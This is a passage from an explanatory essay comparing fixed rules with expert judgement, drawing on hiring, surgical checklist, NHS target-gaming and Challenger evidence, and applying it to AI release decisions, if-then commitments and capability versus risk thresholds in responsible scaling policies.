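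The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting for the applicants and local conditions each manager faced. The finding is also an average, so some of the overrides may well have been wise. Under their theory, a firm could also cap the number of exceptions instead of banning them.

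The calculation changes when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose a rule permits a release, and a dangerous release would do 20 times as much harm as a needless delay. Holding the model back is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. An alarming detail in the logs could therefore justify overriding the rule even if the rule is probably right. Releasing a model that the rule has flagged needs much stronger grounds, because the chance of danger would have to be below about 5 per cent. This supports letting the head of safety overrule a rule only to hold a model back. The 20-to-1 ratio is invented, and the hiring study doesn't test this idea.

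### When can experts be trusted?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition goes right. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, but found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition needs a setting with regular patterns, so that the available signs predict what will happen, and practice with feedback, so that people can learn those patterns. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

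Klein's own evidence came from fire commanders. They usually thought of only one option at a fire, rather than weighing two as he had expected, then pictured how it would play out and adjusted it if they foresaw a problem. They had spent more than a decade learning how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but interviewers drew out the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. One of the interviewers and a colleague then confirmed the signs with nurses at a second hospital and used them to train new staff. A hospital relying only on a published list of warning signs would have missed some of these infections.

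As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

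The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends simple rules, including the rules of thumb that experienced people use. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) discusses managers who treat a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. Researchers compared this rule with a statistical model that estimated each customer's chance of buying again. At a clothing retailer, the managers' rule classified 83 per cent of customers correctly and the model 75 per cent. At an airline, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent.

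Gigerenzer explains such results with the same split between bias and variation. A complicated model fitted to limited data picks up accidents in that data, so another sample would have produced a rather different model. A simple rule is more biased but hardly changes from one sample to the next. He expects simple rules to do better under uncertainty, where nobody can list all the outcomes or give their probabilities. Dawes's results with equal weights are consistent with this. But in both the customer study and Dawes's, researchers could check the rule against what happened, such as whether a customer came back.

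### Why did one checklist study succeed and another fail?

Surgical checklists provide evidence about templates, since the surgeon still makes the decisions. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, team members confirm aloud that they have completed tasks such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics and counting the sponges. Among 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist, 1.5 per cent died in hospital and 11.0 per cent had a serious complication. Among 3,955 treated afterwards, the figures were 0.8 and 7.0 per cent.

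Thousands of hospitals took up checklists. Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and the three months after checklists were introduced at 101 hospitals. Across more than 200,000 operations, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The uncertainty in the death result allows for a fall of about a fifth, but not for one close to the halving in the earlier study.

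Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist as the hospitals in the 2009 study did. In that study, each hospital had a local leader, learned where its own practice was weak, and received training materials and a visit from the researchers. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of education programme, but the province did not require team training. From mid-2010, the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for patients whose checklists were complete, but this may be because staff skipped the checklist in the most desperate cases.

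Managers can raise completion rates for surgical safety checklists. According to *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, the average form at a Croatian hospital went from 78 to 95 per cent complete after a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit. But a complete form does not prove that staff did the checks, such as counting the sponges.

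Ontario's patients also had less to gain. About 60 per cent of the operations there did not involve a hospital stay, and one in five was on the eye. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent in the poorer countries but only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the richer ones, where the fall could have been due to chance.

The 2009 study may also overstate the checklist's benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, with no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the results from two hospitals show how hard it is to tell what caused the improvement. At one, staff took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better teamwork, closer attention or luck could explain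 that drop, but more frequent use of the six steps could not. At the other, the share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent with the checklist, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, mostly because wound infections became rarer.

Two later randomised trials did not settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes a trial of 700 patients in India in which deaths fell but the overall complication rate did not. In a Norwegian trial of 4,475 operations, complications fell, but the researchers excluded the quarter of operations in the checklist group where staff had not complied with the checklist. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist helps most when it gets people to take a step that they often skip and that evidence already supports, such as giving antibiotics.

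### Which findings carry over to AI releases?

The evidence that rules predict better than experts does not extend to AI release decisions, because developers lack the record of outcomes they would need to fit a release rule. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases for each factor before they beat equal weights. By that ratio, a rule that used eight test results would need 120 to 160 past releases with known outcomes. Some of those releases must have ended badly, because a formula cannot be fitted to predict bad outcomes from records that contain none.

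A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If *n* similar releases pass without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). Sixty safe releases are compatible with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each time, and showing that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe releases. These figures also assume that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers are trying to make it more capable. Models that a rule holds back add nothing to the record, because nobody finds out whether they would have been harmless.

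Recht's conditions for rules to do better also fit AI release decisions badly. One condition is that predictions are scored on average. That makes sense for a firm that hires thousands of people, since one poor hire matters little, but a developer can't offset one catastrophic release with 99 good ones. Another is that a computer can read the inputs. It can read a test score, but a tester's unease about the logs is much harder to put into a formula.

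An executive who decides on releases gets little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for developing skilled judgement, because a reckless decision that happens to turn out well looks just like a sound one. People with narrower jobs are best placed to develop that skill. A security tester who thinks an attack will work can run it and find out the same day, so the tester's view of a model's hacking ability deserves more weight than anyone's view of what will happen after release. For decisions that recur thousands of times with checkable results, such as whether to block a suspicious request, a rule fitted to past data may well beat a person, as it did in the older studies.

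The benefit of consistency does carry over, since the error equation holds for any estimate. A rule or a strict template removes the variation that comes from who attended the meeting and how tired they were. How much this helps depends on the rule's bias, which nobody has measured for AI releases. If the rule's test misses a whole kind of danger, the company will make the same mistake at every release. New abilities also make broken-leg cases more likely, because staff wrote the rule before anyone had seen those abilities.

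Deciding in advance what evidence to collect is also worth copying. The Hodgkin's study suggests that specialists can be trusted to notice and record particular features even when their overall verdict is poor. Dawes gives an example with no past outcomes to learn from. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the two sides argued over particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the points equally. The chosen bullet stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and everyone accepted it. The choice was easier than it sounds, since all but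 eight of the bullets were plainly worse than some other.

A developer could divide the work in the same way, with executives deciding which harms matter and specialists rating the model on each. It should be wary of adding up the ratings, though, because a low score in one area would then offset a high score in another. That is reasonable for an applicant's grades and test results, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is no safer for being bad at hacking. Setting a separate limit for each area avoids this problem.

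Independent assessments can also be applied to AI risk, and they don't require a record of past catastrophes. Before the release meeting, a company could ask several people to write down their estimates of each risk without seeing one another's. The average would be less noisy than a typical single estimate, and the spread would show how much the answer depends on whom the company asks. Some assessors should work from the raw logs instead of the same summary, and preferably some should come from outside the company, because people with the same employer and launch date may have a common bias that averaging won't remove.

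The evidence on overrides applies only partly to AI developers. A chief executive with a launch planned has stronger preferences than the hiring managers had, so there is good reason to be suspicious of overrides in favour of release. No developer has enough overrides with known results to repeat the study by Hoffman and colleagues, but developers can make each override easier to check by giving a testable reason for it. For example, a head of safety might release a model despite its high hacking score because it had probably memorised the published attacks. If so, the model should do much worse on unpublished flaws, and testers could check this before the release.

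## How do fixed procedures go wrong?

Companies allow overrides because no rule fits every case. But people deciding without a rule also gradually change their standards and give in to pressure. When a procedure fails, the fair way to judge it is to compare it with what the same people would probably have done using their own judgement.

### Rules that catch the wrong cases

Someone writing a rule has a purpose, such as safe roads, and picks a category that usually matches it, such as driving above 55 miles per hour. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), described rules as entrenched generalisations, which people keep following even in cases where they are false. Judith Wagner DeCew gives his examples in a review of the book. The speed limit is over-inclusive, which means it covers cases outside its purpose, because driving at 60 is sometimes safe. A ban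 on drinking under 21 is under-inclusive, because it leaves out older people who can't drink responsibly.

Schauer did not count a rule's occasional wrong answers as defects. If drivers obeyed the speed limit only when they thought speeding would be dangerous, they would be judging each case and the limit would add nothing. Anyone who wants a rule's predictability has to accept some wrong answers. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations will produce some, since it covers a model that used that much computing inefficiently and misses a smaller one with dangerous skills.

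Ambulance services in England had a target to reach 75 per cent of Category A calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that oddities in the grading rules sometimes gave patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases in Category A. A dispatcher free to judge each call could have put the sicker patient first, but dispatchers might not have agreed on who that was. Some services logged fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls as Category A and others more than 50 per cent, so staff were probably already interpreting "life-threatening" very differently.

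Moving the line exchanges one kind of error for the other. Suppose a developer tests 50 models for hacking skill, 10 of which are in fact dangerous, and holds back any model that reaches the limit. The numbers are invented:

| Limit (successful attacks) | Dangerous models held back | Harmless models held back | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

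To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better test or a second fact about each model.

The usual remedy is to write exceptions into the rule, but nobody foresees every case that needs one. A rule can also go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues point out that experts developed most AI risk management standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. An expiry date forces a review, because the rule lapses after, say, six months unless someone renews it. But if the limit itself lapses, a company too busy to renew it ends up with no limit, so it is safer for the permission to release models to lapse instead.

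### Managing the measure

Most rules test a proxy for what people care about, and the proxy can become unreliable once people's jobs depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart drew this lesson from Britain's attempts to control inflation with money supply targets. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour.

Bevan and Hood illustrate the law with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths among doctors' patients, later applied to the records, would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about the check, he would probably have kept the deaths below the level that triggered it. A formula that fits past records well can therefore become less accurate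 once people know it is being used to judge them.

From 2001, the government gave each public health care organisation in England a published star rating based on its results on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of Category A calls within eight minutes. The eight-minute target became a key part of their ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service managed nearly 70 per cent.

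Some of this improvement existed only in the records. The number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but in some services it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as faster than they were. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. Critics also alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the percentage but leave rural patients waiting longer.

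When hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of patients were dealt with in time, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Another hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

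The targets also did some good. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of those on the waiting list had been waiting that long. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the LSE (Bevan's university), later wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach had worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

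Before these targets, waiting times were left to managers' judgement, and long waits persisted for 40 years. Care can also be poor without a target. In the 1990s, the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate. The hospital did not try to hide the evidence, but the problem still grew into a major scandal.

Using several measures makes gaming harder, but some managers still gamed the star ratings, which had 50 targets. Bevan and Hood cite a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion if they leave out important parts of the job. Bevan and Hood would rather keep people unsure exactly how they will be measured, like drivers who know where a speed camera is but not whether it is working. They also want inspectors to visit in person and auditors to check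 the data. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

An AI developer has more opportunity to game a fixed procedure than the hospitals had, because it usually chooses and runs its own tests. It could ask an outside body to keep the test questions secret and draw a new set for each model, so that engineers couldn't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The limit should stay public so that staff can prepare safeguards in time.

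### Waivers that become routine

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. At each joint, a primary rubber O-ring was meant to hold in the hot gas, with a secondary ring as a backup. In January 1986, a joint on one of Challenger's boosters leaked in cold weather. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Engineers had been finding damaged rings for years. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that gas could erode a primary ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA relied on this 0.005-inch safety margin to keep flying. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Gas had damaged the backup ring as well.

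According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and then for Challenger's final flight.

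When the commission's chairman asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy said NASA had to "address the observations" at the review before each flight. In practice, NASA checked whether the latest damage was within past experience and whether earlier tests still justified flying. Every damaged ring that came back added to that experience, so the standard could loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it.

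In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they understood the problem, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable. But six safe returns were weak evidence, since they were compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 39 per cent on each flight. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking the rules, but according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the supposed violations she examined, including the waivers, complied with NASA's own rules.

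The constraint was also under-inclusive. Mulloy had imposed it because of the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to him that if NASA's analysis had proved wrong for one joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other.

The standard remedy is to log waivers and report them to senior managers, and NASA had required both. Marshall recorded the constraint under a reference number, and Thiokol quoted that number in its own letters, but the Thiokol officials who testified said they had not known about the constraint. NASA's rules also required staff to report constraints to the next level of management, but they did not, and the senior managers responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers.

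Expiry dates would have added little, since each waiver already covered only one flight. Making each further waiver harder to get might have helped. For example, the second could require new test results, and the third approval from someone outside the project. An AI developer could treat repeated overrides of a release limit the same way.

Judgement also failed on the night before the launch, when engineers and managers discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. An automatic rule against launching in colder conditions than on any earlier flight would have prevented the launch.

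However, the need for that rule is easier to see after the accident. A general ban on going beyond past experience would also stop an AI developer from releasing any model more capable than its last one. The developer could instead treat going beyond past experience as a reason for further tests, and not count earlier safe releases as evidence about the new abilities.

### When the form distorts the risk

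Many organisations rate risks on a grid called a risk matrix, with probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 and that the matrix divides each of them at 0.5. A hazard in the upper half of both scales is a high risk, one in the lower half of both is a low risk, and anything else is medium. If the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity, four invented hazards come out like this:

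| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | High |
| B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.485 | Medium |
| C | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | Medium |
| D | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.14 | Low |

B is about a third larger than A but gets a lower rating because its probability is just under the dividing line. The matrix also ranks C above D, although D is the larger risk. For both C and D, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that sum, every medium one has a size below 0.125 and every low one has a size of at least 0.125. When ranking a medium hazard against a low one from this group, the matrix is always wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

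This happens when more severe hazards are less likely. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect that pattern to be common because organisations work to make the worst accidents rare.

Drawing the grid differently can reduce these errors but not remove them. Risks of equal size *n* lie on the curve *p* = *n*/*s*, where *p* is probability and *s* is severity. The cells' straight edges cannot follow this curve. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules Cox worked out to prevent the worst mistakes. For example, a high cell must not share an edge with a low one. The curve through the middle of that edge slopes downwards, so parts of the low cell would contain larger risks than parts of the high cell. Only one layout of a three-by-three grid with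 three ratings satisfies all of Cox's rules. It rates every cell in the least likely row and the least severe column as low.

A three-by-three grid suits scales that stop at 1, but the number of people a disaster can kill has no such limit. A 1 per cent chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, whereas a 90 per cent chance of killing ten amounts to nine. A developer that put both on the grid could rate the first as low risk because it is unlikely. It would do better to assess possible catastrophes separately.

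A matrix can also mislead by rating one event at a time. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example using a matrix from an American military standard. A one-ounce leak that happens five times an hour releases 52.5 pounds in a week, but the matrix gives a single ten-pound leak a higher rating. That may be right for some chemicals, since ten pounds released at once could do more harm than a steady drip. Multiplying a leak's size by its frequency therefore isn't always the correct measure either.

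Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much the flaw matters in practice, using 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81), which is the condition Cox had warned about. But the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, and they produced the error only after adding invented hazards that fitted the same pattern. The matrix was still crude, since risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

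Open judgement would not obviously help here, because people comparing hazards A and B by feel could easily make the same mistake, and they would leave no numbers to check. Multiplying the two estimates is simpler and more accurate. For severe AI risks, where nobody has a reliable probability, a developer can write down a range and the reasons for it. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, executives need to know that, and a cell marked "low" leaves it out.

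### Responsibility passes to the form

Before each shuttle flight, contractors and managers at each level certified in writing that their parts were ready. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had followed this process for Challenger "in a procedural sense". The certificates and reviews made a stack of paper several inches thick, but contained nothing about the O-ring problem. Senior managers depended on the project teams for their information. Vaughan found that NASA staff who had followed all the rules were convinced they had done everything possible to make the mission safe.

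A form can change what people think they are responsible for. An executive who approves a launch after weighing the evidence is vouching for the launch, but an engineer who signs one box out of thirty may feel responsible only for that box and assume that other people have covered the rest. The people who prepared the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft similarly treated their task as paperwork.

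Adding more signatures can make this worse. If one careful reviewer misses 20 per cent of serious faults, three equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss less than 1 per cent (0.2³ = 0.008). But if each is less careful because the other two are there, and so misses 60 per cent, the three would together miss about 22 per cent (0.6³ = 0.216), slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

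A company can keep staff from treating a completed form as proof of safety by naming one person who must explain, in their own words, why a release is safe enough and what the best argument against it is. After a few releases, though, staff may start copying a standard explanation from the last file. An outside reviewer could spot this quickly by reading several explanations side by side.

Responsibility can also get lost when there is no form. On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers explained their worries about the cold in a first telephone call. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, understood them to be recommending a delay. His colleague Stanley Reinartz heard only questions to look into and decided not to inform the next level of management. The senior managers who approved the launch never learned that Thiokol had at first advised against it in writing.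 If Thiokol could have sent a one-line form, marked "launch" or "delay", straight to those managers, they would have known there was a disagreement to settle.

### Checking the procedure itself

A developer can tell whether its rule works only by checking how its decisions turned out, including those nobody questioned. If it reviews only the models it held back, it may learn that its limit is too strict, but it cannot learn that it is too loose. It also needs to retest some of the models that passed easily, using newer methods, and compare the results with reports of misuse.

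The number of overrides is hard to interpret without the reasons for them. If executives never override a rule, the rule may be excellent, or they may have stopped thinking about it. If they override it several times for the same reason, the company should probably either write that reason into the rule as an exception, so that people can examine it openly, or stop accepting it. NASA, which issued seven waivers for one damaged seal, should have made that choice.

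The people who do the checking must be able to report bad news without suffering for it. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories answered for the same production figures as the factory managers, and Bevan and Hood note that these officials ignored or even encouraged gaming. At NASA, the commission that investigated the Challenger accident called for an independent safety office with authority over safety throughout the agency, but the safety offices at NASA's centres were still funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too, and engineers had come to accept it much as they had accepted the damaged O-rings. An AI developer's internal reviewers have the same problem if their budget or promotion depends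 on the executive who wants the release.

Each of these repairs also makes the procedure longer. A team that adds a question after every mistake may end up with a form so long that staff fill it in without thinking. Deleting questions that have not changed a decision in years would shorten the form, but a question about a rare disaster can go unused for years and still be needed. Before deleting a question, the company could put a made-up case through the process, with a serious fault that only that question should catch, and see whether anyone notices.

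## How can a threshold rule decide whether an AI system is released?

Developers have mostly built their release rules around if-then commitments. A company promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a specified capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Until it finds the capability in testing, the company may continue as before.

### Where if-then commitments came from

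The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR wanted each developer to publish a policy stating which test results would make it unsafe to build more capable models, what protections the developer needed, how it would test for early warning signs, and whether it would pause if the protections fell behind. The policy would also explain how outsiders could check all this and how the company could change the policy.

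METR hoped to win over both people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about when dangerous capabilities would appear, but they could agree on what a company should do once its tests found one. METR acknowledged that this depends on the tests being accurate enough. It also expected voluntary policies to fall short without regulation.

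Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop if-then commitments, described their general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." His detailed example of one commitment shows how much a developer has to settle before it can use such a rule to make a decision.

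### From a threat to a decision

In Karnofsky's example, the threat is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer want to, but the model would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model.

The developer next describes the capability that would make the threat real, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 per cent, and imagines that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Without such details, one tester could decide that a model has reached the tripwire when it can explain textbook biology, while another could wait until it can design new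 diseases.

Researchers then test the model. In the ideal experiment, they would tell a group of novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a group who had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can give novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. This is slow and expensive, so a cheaper method is to have human experts advise novices over a chat service, note where the novices get stuck, and later put the same questions to a model. The cheapest method is to give the model a written exam in biology and chemistry.

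A cheap test is informative mainly when the model does badly. Answering exam questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that fails the exam probably can't do the harder job, but passing doesn't show that it can. As models improve, fewer of them fail, and the developer must either pay for harder tests or assume that a model that passes can guide the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

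Because the developer tests only at intervals and safeguards take time to build, it also sets a warning level below the tripwire. Reaching the warning level triggers the same safeguards while the system is still some way from having the dangerous capability.

The safeguards in Karnofsky's example must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both are necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. To check the first requirement, testers, perhaps from outside the company, try to get the advice out of the model. The developer counts the safeguard as sufficient only if the testers fail.

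If testers defeat a safeguard, the developer improves it and tests again. METR said that a developer that cannot stop users from misusing a model should not deploy it, even to its own staff. It said that a developer that cannot protect the model's weights should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with the same dangerous capability until its security is good enough. Karnofsky went further, saying that a developer that cannot put the safeguards in place should not even store the model.

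A commitment works as a rule only if the company has decided in advance which safeguards each capability requires. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed capabilities and safeguards but left staff to match them case by case, so reaching a threshold did not determine exactly what had to happen next. Karnofsky doubted that if-then commitments suit harms that build up through many small incidents, since no single test result marks the point where they become serious. He preferred to monitor for such harms and respond as problems arose.

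### Making a trigger measurable

Some capabilities are harder to define than advice on weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that automate research, including research on AI. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger arrives sooner. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as double the normal rate of progress, because executives could argue indefinitely about whether the phrase alone applied.

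Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. These gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Progress at double the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. By its own numbers, if computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold combined gain that doubled progress requires. That is three normal years of algorithmic improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

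The definition also specifies what counts as a normal pace of progress. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or more computers, caused much of the speed-up. This last condition still takes judgement, because two teams could agree that progress had been 81-fold but disagree about the cause.

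Waiting for a full year of results would make the trigger useless as a warning, so Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Relying on a forecast leaves more room for argument. Without measuring the pace of progress, Anthropic also considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

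### Should the limit be on capability or on risk?

A model's risk depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared everyone else is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider limiting the risk itself. For instance, a company might decide that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

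Older industries routinely use thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, companies whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

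A developer could apply a risk threshold directly, by estimating each model's risk and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the threshold. It could also use the risk threshold to set its capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept no more than 0.001 extra catastrophic attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. It expects five groups a year to attempt an attack, and thinks the model would give each a 10 per cent chance of success, compared with almost none without the model. That makes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 extra attacks a year, which is 500 times the limit. The company could release the model only if its safeguards stopped at least 499 of every 500 attempts to get the model's help.

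If the best available safeguards stop only 19 attempts in 20, the company has to set a lower capability threshold. The highest acceptable chance of success, *u*, follows from 5 × 0.05 × *u* = 0.001, so *u* is 0.4 per cent. A model that gives each group a better chance than that is over the threshold. These numbers are invented, and a real company would, in effect, have to invent many of its own. If 50 groups tried instead of five, the limit would fall to 0.04 per cent, and an AI company has little way of knowing which number of groups is closer to the truth.

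Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled kind. A company can measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that it doesn't unintentionally tolerate a much larger risk from biology than from hacking. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder to loosen the limit to suit a finished model. The company may still be tempted to lower the risk estimate instead, which it can do by changing a few uncertain assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

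A main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are still unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who might attack and how. Agreeing on a limit is also difficult. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability considered acceptable ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, so a developer copying another industry's limit could choose a strict or a lenient one.

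They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This seems better for now, because a calculation like the one above is more useful for exposing a company's assumptions than for deciding whether to release a system. The calculation shows that safeguards good enough for five attackers are inadequate for fifty, which a capability threshold alone would not show.

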